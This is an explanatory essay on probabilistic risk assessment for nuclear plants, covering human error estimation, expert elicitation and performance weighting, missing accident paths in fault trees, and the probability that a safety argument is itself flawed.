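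In this case the error probably made the fire look more dangerous than it was. The committee also objected to using the exponential model for repair times, where it can understate the risk. Every repair takes some minimum time, but the model allows a chance of finishing almost at once.

The committee declined to say whether 1 in 300 was about right, or whether Browns Ferry had been a near miss. It would call a meteorite that lands a hundred yards away a near miss, because meteorites land at random. It would not say the same of the hundreds of cars that pass within five feet of a driver on a two-way street each day, because each follows a course set by its own driver. The committee found few random elements at Browns Ferry, and none that dominated what happened. Its method seems right to me, but it leaves the regulator without a number for the fire.

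It advised concentrating on the events that set off common cause failures, because most of them were known and could be listed. Its list included fires, earthquakes, violence, explosions, massive electrical failures, human error, floods and storms. A plant with a good enough defence against fire does not need a precise estimate of how many systems a fire would disable.

### Estimating human error

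Human error is probably the hardest item on that list to defend against. In the study's results, it dominated the failure probability of several systems, because people make mistakes in individual tasks more often than components break.

Human reliability analysis is the part of PRA that estimates how often people will fail at the tasks a plant depends on. The study's analysis drew on the work of Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, who developed the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann later expanded THERP into a manual, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980).

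An analyst using THERP divides a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge, finding the right switch and turning it. Each step becomes a fork in a tree, with one branch for success and one for error. The analyst gives each error a basic probability and adjusts it for conditions that affect performance. In the Reactor Safety Study, these conditions included stress, the layout of controls and displays, training, written instructions, and whether another person checks the work. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results for the paths that end in failure, allowing for errors that someone notices and corrects.

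Assuming that human errors are independent can also understate the risk. Suppose an operator leaves a valve closed with probability 0.01, and a colleague who checks the valve misses the mistake with probability 0.01. If the two errors are independent, both happen 1 time in 10,000. But the colleague may trust the operator and barely look. If the colleague always missed the operator's mistake, both errors would happen 1 time in 100.

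For linked human errors, the study again used the median of a lognormal distribution, which gives 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean of the same two bounds is about 1 in 200. The choice of average matters much less than for the control rods, because these bounds are only a hundredfold apart instead of a millionfold.

THERP later used five levels of dependence, from none to complete. After the first person makes a mistake, "low" dependence raises the second person's error probability from *N* to (1 + 19*N*)/20, and "high" dependence raises it to (1 + *N*)/2. In the valve example, both people fail about once in 1,700 times with low dependence and once in 200 with high dependence. The formulas make the calculation consistent, but an analyst still has to judge how closely the two people's errors are linked.

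The evidence for the error rates was weak. Few relevant records existed for reactors, partly because nobody had had much reason to collect them, so much of the data came from other industries, and expert opinion filled the remaining gaps. The Lewis Committee defended the use of outside data because it considered the performance of well-trained people running other complex systems relevant. None of its members specialized in human error. The specialists it consulted thought the estimates were well done, but nobody had reviewed them in depth, and the committee was surprised that so few of the study's critics had commented on them.

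Timing is also difficult to represent. An operator's action may help only if it is taken within a few minutes, and a tree of successes and failures doesn't easily show that deadline.

Operators can rescue a plant as well as endanger it. The staff at Browns Ferry made mistakes, such as waiting too long to use water on the fire, but the committee credits their improvisation with saving the reactor. An analyst can list the actions in a written procedure but not those that operators will improvise in an emergency. The committee therefore thought that the study had quite likely underrated the operators. It also suspected that the team had missed accident sequences in which human error would have serious consequences, as it did at Three Mile Island six months after the committee reported. The committee saw no easy way to weigh these two effects against each other, so it could not say whether the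 study's treatment of people overstated or understated the risk.

### Testing the predictions on real crews

Simulators let researchers test some of these predictions without waiting for an accident. For *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its partners had 14 crews of licensed operators respond to simulated accidents at a research centre in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods, some based on THERP, to predict how the crews would perform. Staff assessed the crews without knowing the predictions, and a group reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

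Each crew faced an easy and a hard version of two accidents. One was a ruptured tube in a steam generator, which transfers heat from the reactor's water to separate water that becomes steam to drive the turbine. The crews had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it. In the easy version, all 14 crews succeeded. In the hard version, the radiation readings that would normally help to identify the damaged generator had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not complete the task as required.

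The predicted error probabilities for the same task varied widely between methods, even though every team had the same detailed description. Some were too low for the hardest tasks. Many of the analyses ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty, and some gave similar probabilities to very easy and very hard ones. No method consistently overestimated error. This matters because regulators often assume that certain simple methods do, and so can safely be used to screen out unimportant cases.

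The predictions were poor partly because analysts often expected good emergency procedures to lead all the crews through much the same steps. In the hard version of the other accident, a loss of feedwater, two of the three water-level readings for the steam generators were wrong. Some crews had the trends on display but were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring feedwater that they did not work out the real levels. Other analysts identified the right difficulties in their written assessments but did not reflect them in their probabilities.

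The loss-of-feedwater tests also exposed an error in the opposite direction. If the steam generators cannot remove the heat, a crew can cool the reactor directly by releasing hot coolant and pumping in cold water. Some crews had not started this when the steam generators ran dry, but every one of those crews started before the core would have been damaged. Most of the analyst teams had used THERP's rules for dependence, under which one failure makes the next more likely, and their predictions for this second chance were too pessimistic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that analysts consider how new information can help a crew recover, instead of concentrating on whether the same people are using the same procedure.

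These tests are much better at exposing bad estimates for hard tasks than for easy ones. Seven failures among 14 crews put the true failure rate between about 23% and 77%, with 95% confidence, so a prediction of 1 in 100 is too low. If none of the 14 crews fails, the true rate could still be as high as 19%, so the result is no help in choosing between predictions of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

The international study also could not reliably separate the effect of a method from the effect of the people using it, because nearly every team used a different method. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) addressed this with a smaller test on an American plant's simulator, in which more than one team applied each method. In a separate summary, *Lessons learned from the US HRA empirical study*, Forester, Dang and colleagues report that analysts could apply parts of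 the methods differently, which could lead to different results. The probability assigned to an operator's mistake can therefore depend on who does the analysis, even when everyone follows the same method.

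## Obtaining probabilities from experts

When analysts lack failure records, as they did for many human errors, they have to ask a specialist for a subjective probability, meaning the specialist's degree of belief. The Reactor Safety Study relied on many of these probabilities, and critics objected that they were only opinions. Lewis and colleagues agreed that they were opinions but considered them necessary, because the study could not have reached any numerical conclusions without them. They wanted analysts to label these probabilities clearly and state the limits within which they are valid.

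The committee pointed out that opinions can be accurate, and gave horse racing as an example. The odds at the start of a race come from the judgement of handicappers and bettors, and over many races they closely match the results. The example is weak support for trusting reactor engineers' estimates, because bettors see results all day and lose money when they are wrong, while an engineer who estimates how often a valve will stick during a core melt may never learn whether the estimate was right.

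The committee defended these numbers because Rasmussen's team had used expert opinion only for single steps in an accident, not for the probability of a core melt as a whole, which is roughly what the Atomic Energy Commission had asked its experts for in 1957. For many of those steps, the team could ask people who knew that type of event. The committee feared very large errors only where there was no experience at all, as with a rupture of the pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the reactor core. It advised extra caution with any result that depended heavily on a judgement made without experience.

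A vessel rupture is also a bad case for PRA because it needs few other failures to cause an accident. Most accident sequences require several failures, so the analyst multiplies a doubtful probability by others with better support. Engineers do not design emergency cooling to cope with a burst vessel, so the estimated probability of the accident depends almost entirely on the estimate for the rupture.

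### The NUREG-1150 procedure

In the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeated the Reactor Safety Study's analysis with newer methods for five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom. The resulting report, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990, usually called NUREG-1150), relied on experts mainly for what happens after the core is damaged, such as whether molten fuel would break through the containment. Test results and computer models often gave incomplete or conflicting answers to these questions.

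The first draft, in 1987, also used expert opinion, but without a formal procedure run by specialists in elicitation. Most reviewers criticised this. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, describe the principles that the project then adopted, which included choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid common biases and documenting the results fully. The project team repeated the whole exercise for its second draft in 1989:

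1. The team chose the issues that it expected to contribute most to the risk. The panels had time for only a limited number, so project staff settled the others less formally.
2. It assembled seven panels from national laboratories, universities, government and industry. Only one of them dealt with the frequency of core damage.
3. Specialists in elicitation taught the panel members how to express uncertainty as probabilities.
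4. Other specialists presented the evidence on each issue, and the panel discussed it, so that everyone started with about the same knowledge.
5. The experts had several weeks to read, consult colleagues and do their own calculations. Some panels then met again.
6. Each expert met privately with a trained interviewer, gave a probability distribution instead of a single value, and wrote down the reasons for it.
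7. The team averaged the distributions, giving every expert the same weight.

If experts share evidence in a group discussion but give their probabilities in private interviews, a forceful colleague is less able to dictate everyone's estimates.

A computer then sampled from the averaged distributions, as Rasmussen's team had done with failure rates, but this time using Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each distribution into equally probable intervals and draws from every one, so it covers the full range in fewer runs.

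*Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor, 1990) gave the commissioners a nine-member special committee's findings on the second draft of NUREG-1150. Herbert Kouts, a former member of the Lewis Committee, chaired the committee, and Rasmussen was a member. The committee preferred the new procedure for obtaining expert opinion to the usual practice, in which analysts make informal judgements and do not always document them. But it still thought expert opinion less defensible than experiments or well-tested computer models, and it was concerned that the results might not be reproducible.

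It also found that the panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience. The workload was sometimes excessive. Many experts had to produce several thousand numbers, with written support, and it seems unlikely that anyone has that many considered opinions about molten fuel.

The event trees for the later stages of an accident had about 100 questions each, and the committee thought this was more detailed than anyone's understanding of the physics. It recommended dividing a problem finely so that nothing important is missed, but assigning probabilities only at the level of detail that existing knowledge supports. This limits the Lewis Committee's argument, because splitting an accident into steps makes the judgements easier only if somebody has experience of the steps.

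In some cases the team used opinion where it could have calculated. Experts argued that cooling equipment would fail 70 to 80% of the time if the surrounding air became hotter than the equipment's approved limit, but nobody calculated how hot the equipment itself would get. The committee would have preferred the team to do that calculation and then ask experts to criticise it. In another case, a panel estimated the pressure at which a containment building would fail if pressure rose over several hours. The team later realised that pressure could rise within seconds. Staff at Sandia National Laboratories, which led the work, extended the panel's estimates to these rapid rises without consulting it again.

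### Averages and outliers

The method of averaging can matter as much as the opinions. Suppose one expert is 90% confident that a percentage lies between 5 and 25, with a median of 15, and another is 90% confident that it lies between 40 and 60, with a median of 50. An analyst who averages the bounds would report a 90% interval from 22.5 to 42.5. This is as narrow as either expert's interval, even though the two intervals don't overlap. If both experts spread their belief evenly between their stated percentiles, they give that range an average probability of only 13%.

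Averaging experts' probabilities rather than their percentiles produces a distribution with two humps, which preserves the disagreement. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) cites a comparison of such methods across 33 expert studies. In 18 of them, averaging the percentiles gave distributions that failed a test of accuracy at the 5% level.

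Averaging experts' probabilities can give one expert great influence over the mean. If four experts put the yearly frequency of an event at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in 100,000 but the mean is about 1 in 4,800. The fifth expert accounts for 96% of the mean.

NUREG-1150 used two sets of seismic hazard estimates, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds. The two groups gave very different estimates of seismic risk. Large earthquakes account for most of the risk even when far away, so the results depended on how quickly shaking weakened with distance in the models.

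EPRI's scientists agreed on weights for three models based on how well each fitted the data. They gave 50% to a model they had checked against nearly 600 recordings from the eastern United States, and 25% to each of the other two. Livermore asked five experts to divide their weight among eight models and averaged the answers. Four gave no weight to one model, G16-A3. The fifth, who had created it, gave it 100%, so its average weight was 20%.

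According to the review that Taylor forwarded, this one expert's choice was the main reason Livermore's hazard estimates were consistently higher and more uncertain than EPRI's. The difference was especially large in the means and for plants built on rock. The medians were fairly consistent from site to site. EPRI had a representative on the special committee and Livermore did not, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

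Using the median would have removed most of the dispute, but it would also have almost ignored the fifth expert, who might have been right. A regulator who wants the expected number of accidents needs the mean. If G16-A3 really had a 20% chance of being the correct model, its influence was justified. The weakness was that the 20% came from the size of the panel. With ten experts and the same single supporter, the model would have received 10%.

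The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published guidelines for such disputes in 1997. Its chair was Robert Budnitz, another former member of the Lewis Committee. SSHAC concluded that the main pitfalls in these studies were more often procedural than technical. Its guidelines distinguish a proponent, who argues for a particular model, from an evaluator, who weighs all the models, including their own. Panel members have to act as evaluators and defend their judgements to one another.

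The goal is a distribution that represents the views of the wider scientific community. In the most elaborate studies, a person or small team called the technical facilitator/integrator runs the discussions and is responsible for the result. The integrator need not weight everyone equally. For example, if one panel member in five supports a model that only one seismologist in 50 would support, the integrator can reduce the model's weight. This would have helped with G16-A3, but it replaces a mechanical rule with the integrator's judgement, which could also be wrong.

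Expert elicitation remains in regular use. The regulator's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) recommends it for questions that have too little relevant data or are too complex to model accurately.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts. In his "classical model", experts answer the study's questions and a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For every question they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how the analyst turns the seed answers into weights for the experts.

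The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's percentiles are accurate, the true answers should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares *p*, and the shares that the expert actually gets *s*. The analyst measures the difference between them with

I(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ),

which is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. For *M* seed questions and an accurate expert, 2*M* × I(*s*, *p*) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for comparing counts with expectations. The calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance.

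Suppose that, on ten questions, one true answer falls below the expert's 5th percentile, four fall in each of the two middle intervals, and one falls above the 95th percentile. Then I(*s*, *p*) is 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. An accurate expert would get 0.89 or more 83% of the time, so the calibration score is 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a score of 1 would require half an answer in each outer interval.

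An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide intervals, so the model also scores information. The analyst sets a range for each question that covers all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, usually with an extra 10% at each end, and calculates the share of that range, *r*ₖ, that each of the expert's four intervals occupies. The information score is

Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ),

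averaged over the questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads belief evenly over the whole range, and it rises as the expert concentrates belief in a smaller part of it.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Here is how this works for three experts on ten questions about percentages, with a range of 0 to 100 and a cutoff of 0.05:

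| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Typical 90% interval | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 30 to 70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 40 to 60 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 45 to 55 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0 |

Expert C gives the narrowest intervals, but six of the ten true answers fall outside them. Even without the cutoff, C would receive a weight of only about 0.3%, because calibration scores vary much more than information scores.

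Suppose the study needs a percentage that nobody knows. A and B both have a median of 50 and give their usual intervals, but C is 90% confident that the answer is between 80 and 90. The chance that the answer is above 75 is 34% with equal weights and 4% with the weights in the table.

The analyst usually chooses the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. Having a cutoff also means that, in the long run, experts get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

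Calibration scores look more precise than they are. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who give identical 90% intervals and differ only in four medians. The second expert's four medians are exactly right, but the model counts an exact match as falling in the interval just below the median. As a result, the second expert's calibration score is 0.39, compared with 0.83 for the first. If their information scores were equal, the more accurate expert would get less than half the weight of the other. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores that are well above 0.05, but the weights still depend on those differences.

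They also recommend at least 15 seed questions for most studies, instead of the eight to ten that Cooke originally suggested. The best seed questions come from the same field as the real ones and have answers that will become known soon after the interviews. When the subject is new, the analyst may have to take seed questions from a neighbouring one. A study of a parasite that had recently reached a species of oyster used seed questions about other combinations of parasites and oysters. An analyst who asks experts about an accident that has never happened, such as an AI catastrophe, faces the same problem.

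Skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another. This is worrying for PRA because estimating the probability of common cause failures requires judging dependence.

### Do performance weights predict better?

Colson and Cooke found that, in studies from 2006 to 2015, Cooke's method beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 cases on the seed questions, which are the questions used to set its weights. This is an easy test because the weights were set using the same answers. The answers to the questions of interest rarely become known, so researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

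The early results were mixed. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and each is weighted by how well their probability fits the tosses. If there are equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts get equal weight and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. Remove one tail, and the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, so the removed tail is given a probability of only 32%. Removing a head instead lowers the forecast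 for heads to 32%.

The bias is real, but the example also shows that the method's weights can depend heavily on a single answer. Colson and Cooke say that removing one seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

Later tests held back more questions at once. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke applied a corrected version of the same code to their 33 studies. When they used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, performance weighting did better in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of it doing better in at least 26 would be 1 in 1,000. When they used 20% of the questions, it did better in only 19, which is not statistically significant.

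The advantage of performance weighting over equal weighting also shrank on new questions. Its combined score was on average 3.4 times the equal-weight score on the questions that had set the weights, but 1.4 times on new questions when 80% of the seed questions set the weights. The results varied widely between studies, from less than half to more than seven times the equal-weight score. Performance weighting tended to do better when the panel included at least one accurate expert.

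The combined score multiplies calibration by information. On new questions, the performance-weighted distributions had about three quarters of the calibration score of the equally weighted ones but twice the information. Multiplying these ratios gives 1.5, close to the overall advantage of performance weighting. Performance weighting therefore scored higher because its distributions were narrower, even though they were somewhat less accurate.

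The test was also poor at detecting overconfidence, because a study with ten seed questions had only two left for testing. Colson and Cooke point out that this affects both methods equally, but it also makes the comparison between them depend more on the information score.

For many decisions, narrower distributions would be worth a small loss of calibration. That trade-off is harder to justify for catastrophes, where much of the expected harm can come from the upper end of the distribution. An analyst who uses performance weights for such a risk should probably also report the equally weighted result.

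### How overconfident are experts?

Most of the experts in Cooke's database did badly on their seed questions. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. If all of them had been statistically accurate, only about 5% would be expected to score that low. Colson and Cooke found in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate.

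An expert can score low through overconfidence or by giving medians that are consistently too high or too low. Whatever the cause, most of these specialists gave probabilities that the correct answers contradicted, even though the questions were in or near their own fields.

Combining the experts' distributions helped a great deal. Hanea and Nane scored 222 combined distributions from 74 studies, and fewer than 7% scored below 0.05. A third of the combined distributions gave the experts equal weights. Combining probably helped because averaging the probabilities of people who disagree produces a wider distribution than most of them would give alone.

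Expert overconfidence could have a very large effect on the expected frequencies in a PRA. Suppose an expert gives a failure rate an error factor of 10 and the analyst assumes a lognormal distribution, as Rasmussen's team did. The mean is then 2.7 times the median. If the expert's 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, the error factor should have been about 275, and the mean about 340 times the median. Few engineers would believe a mean that high, and it is that high partly because of the lognormal's long tail.

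Seed questions can reveal that kind of mistake because even a few experts produce dozens of intervals to check. They are much less useful for very small probabilities because, by the rule of three, checking them could take tens of thousands of questions.

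## Accident paths that the analysts leave out

The total risk calculated from an event tree includes only the accident sequences that the analyst drew on it. A sequence with a failure rate ten times too low still adds something to the total, but a missing sequence adds nothing, and widening the error factors on the others can't account for the missing one. Asking experts doesn't solve this either, because they give probabilities only for the events that the analyst thought to ask about. Engineers call this the problem of completeness, meaning whether the analysis includes every accident path that matters to the total risk.

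### The argument from where the radioactivity is

Rasmussen's team expected to be asked whether it had left out any accident paths, so it began with the possible sources of a release and listed every place in a plant that held a significant amount of radioactivity. The core held by far the most. The spent fuel pool was second, holding on average about half as much fuel as the core, followed by the shipping casks and the tanks for waste gas and liquid.

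About 98% of the radioactivity stays inside the fuel as long as the fuel is cooled, so a large release requires melted fuel. Only a loss of coolant or a transient can melt the fuel in the core. Spent fuel gives off much less heat and would overheat only if the pool lost nearly all its water. The team judged releases from spent fuel to be unlikely, and small compared with those from the core.

The team then screened thousands of paths that could lead to melted fuel. It drew on more than 20 years of accident analysis and added failures that nobody had analysed before, such as a rupture of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that nobody could prove the list complete, but thought the team was unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

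This argument is strong for how accidents end but much weaker for how they begin. Whatever goes wrong, the plant has to pass through one of a few physical states before it releases much radioactivity, and an analyst can check those states one at a time. A tsunami that floods several reactors at once, as at Fukushima in 2011, overheats the fuel just as a broken pipe does, but the analyst still has to think of the tsunami. If the tree already has a branch for losing all electric power, omitting the tsunami makes the frequency on that branch too low, which is probably harder to notice than a missing branch.

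The team also knew that it had not fully covered sabotage. Many people had asked it to examine the subject, but it found no convincing way to estimate the probability of an attack on any target. It believed that saboteurs would find it difficult to cause an accident with large public consequences. That may be right, but leaving an attack out of the total risk has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

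### How much could be missing

Lewis and colleagues asked whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had omitted only small contributions to the overall risk. They called a contribution significant if it changed that risk by a factor of two or more. They did not ask for literal completeness, because nobody can draw a tree of everything that might happen to a reactor.

An important sequence could be missing because the team never thought of it or because the team discarded it too early. The committee was not very worried about early discards, because Rasmussen's team had made rough estimates of the improbable sequences it dropped and found that they added up to little. The committee had no reason to doubt this, though it had not checked the sum independently. It did have doubts about whole classes of initiating events, such as fires, earthquakes and accidents started by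 people.

The committee was of "mixed minds" about sequences that nobody had thought of. In the three years since the study's publication, engineers had recalculated several sequences but found no new one that doubled or tripled the total. If large unlisted risks existed, plants might also have begun to produce precursors, real events that complete part of an accident path but stop short of the accident. Nobody had recognised any, with the possible exception of the fire at Browns Ferry. Some members concluded that the missing sequences could raise the study's result by a small factor at most, not by a factor of ten or more. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

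The lack of precursors is stronger evidence against unlisted paths when only a small share of precursors lead to a melt. Suppose unlisted paths made core melts ten times as frequent as the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If one precursor in 100 led to a melt, the 300 reactor-years of experience should have included 13 or 14 precursors from these paths, and seeing none would be strong evidence against such paths. If one in ten led to a melt, the expected number is only 1.35, and the chance of seeing none is 26%. Engineers also have to recognise a precursor when it happens, which is difficult if they have never thought of the accident it could lead to.

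Frank von Hippel was less optimistic, and doubted that PRA could show the summed probability of the "many known and unknown accident sequences" leading to core melt to be well below the limit set by experience. Because his objection doesn't depend on naming a missing sequence, it is hard to answer and hard for a regulator to act on.

Showing that the list of accident sequences is complete also gets harder as a plant gets safer. Suppose the listed sequences have a combined probability of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and the unlisted ones 1 in 100,000, or 17% of the total risk. If engineers use the analysis to make the listed sequences ten times rarer, the plant becomes four times safer, but the unlisted sequences account for two thirds of the remaining risk.

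### A car that will not start

Psychologists have tested whether people notice what is missing from a fault tree. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Its six named branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems".

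*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which one group of students saw the whole tree, a second saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel and other engine branches. All the students were told that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. Each student then imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many delays belonged to each branch.

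Students who saw the whole tree assigned 7.8 of the 100 delays to "all other problems" and 39 to starting, ignition and mischief together. The second group should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems". Its members only doubled the original figure, to about 15:

| Where the 100 delays should go when the tree omits starting, ignition and mischief | Expected from the full tree | Roughly what students gave |
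|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and other engine problems | 53 | 85 |
| All other problems | 47 | 15 |

So people assigned about four fifths of the missing delays to the branches that were still shown. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a later experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, however, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they still did not adjust completely.

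Some of this may have been reasonable. A person who gets a tidy diagram from a researcher may assume that it includes the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying the credibility of the cover story. They also tested two other explanations, that the missing causes do not come to mind and that people are unsure which causes belong under "all other". Trust in the diagram seems a less plausible explanation for mechanics, who could compare it with their own experience. Even if the explanation is correct, it is not very reassuring about reactors, because a regulator or a member of the public who reads a risk assessment makes the same assumption about the engineers who wrote it.

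Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a problem more weight when a fault tree showed it as two branches instead of one. An analyst who understands pumps well but floods poorly will probably draw many branches for pumps and one for floods, and readers may conclude that pumps are the main danger.

An important difference between the experiment and PRA is that the students were dividing up 100 failures that had already happened, whereas Rasmussen's team was estimating how many there would be. In a second study, Slovic and colleagues found an error closer to the one that would matter for a reactor. People who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

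Still, leaving out half the named branches need not make the total badly wrong. An analyst who knew the exact frequencies for the battery, fuel and other engine problems, and added up only those, would get 53% of the true failure rate. The true rate would be 1.9 times the estimate, just short of the Lewis Committee's threshold for a significant omission. To be wrong by a factor of 100, the analyst would have to miss paths that were together 99 times as likely as everything on the tree. An omission that large is hard to imagine for cars, which often fail to start for familiar reasons, but much easier to imagine when the tree adds up to one in a billion.

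### Several teams, one plant

Another way to look for omissions is to have separate teams analyse the same plant. The European Commission's research centre at Ispra, in Italy, organised such exercises on reactor systems in the 1980s. Around 2000, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant for a European project called ASSURANCE. Their estimates of how often the same accident would occur differed by orders of magnitude, but the teams that ranked accidents by probability largely agreed on the ranking.

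A spread that wide means some of the estimates must be badly wrong. If one team estimates 1 in 10,000 and another estimates 1 in a million, at least one is off by a factor of ten or more. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because teams that share training and handbooks may all leave out the same path. The result on ranking fits the Lewis Committee's view that PRA is better at comparing accident sequences than at giving their absolute probabilities.

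### The chance that the whole argument is wrong

A missing path is one of several ways in which a risk calculation can fail. The theory behind it might be wrong, or somebody might have made an arithmetic mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way to allow for all of these at once. They point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

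P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The analyst's report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The second half of the formula covers the case where the argument is unsound.

Take the cooling system with two pumps and one valve. Multiplying the failure rates gave an accident about 2 times in 10 million years. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and that the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 if it does. The overall probability is then

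(0.0000002 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) = 0.0000102,

or about 1 in 100,000 per year. That is roughly fifty times the calculated figure, and 98% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. More careful work on the pumps would hardly change the answer.

The correction matters only when the calculated probability is very small. Here are four cases with the same 1% chance of a flaw and the same 1 in 1,000 risk if there is one:

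| Calculated probability | Probability after allowing for a flaw | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1.2 times |
| 2 in 10 million | 1 in 98,000 | 51 times |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times |

The Lewis Committee's weighted average of rival models has nearly the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula, but it holds only if the list of models is complete, which in practice it never is. Ord and colleagues in effect add a final entry for everything that nobody has modelled.

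Errors in published papers give a rough idea of how often careful arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of a large database of biomedical papers, in which journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. The estimated rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. None of these papers was a reactor study, and most of the errors were surely harmless, but a 1% chance of a serious flaw seems fairly modest in comparison.

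Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. A calculation can be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric. A model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. A theory can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

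The Castle Bravo nuclear test is the closest example of a missing accident path. Its designers understood the physics and knew the stakes were high, but they left out from their calculations a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Some worried that collisions could create a black hole, or produce "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself. Others worried that a collision might tip space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light.

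The usual argument that particle colliders are safe is that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, many of them at higher energies, and the Moon and stars have survived. One influential analysis used this argument to put the risk from strange matter at less than 2 in a billion per year of running the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

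In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because even if planets were often destroyed in this way, anyone around to consider the question would be living on one that had survived. They corrected for this and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

The new limit was 2,000 times lower than the old one. The case shows that experts can rely for years on a seriously flawed safety argument, but the flaw had not led them to miss a disaster. It is some evidence that such arguments have a high chance of being flawed, but no evidence that the risk is high when they are.

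Physicists published no probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In a talk at Oxford, Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had analysed the collider's safety, spoke of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. The physics may imply that figure, but the overall probability must also include the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. That product would also have to be below 1 in 10⁴⁰, and no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

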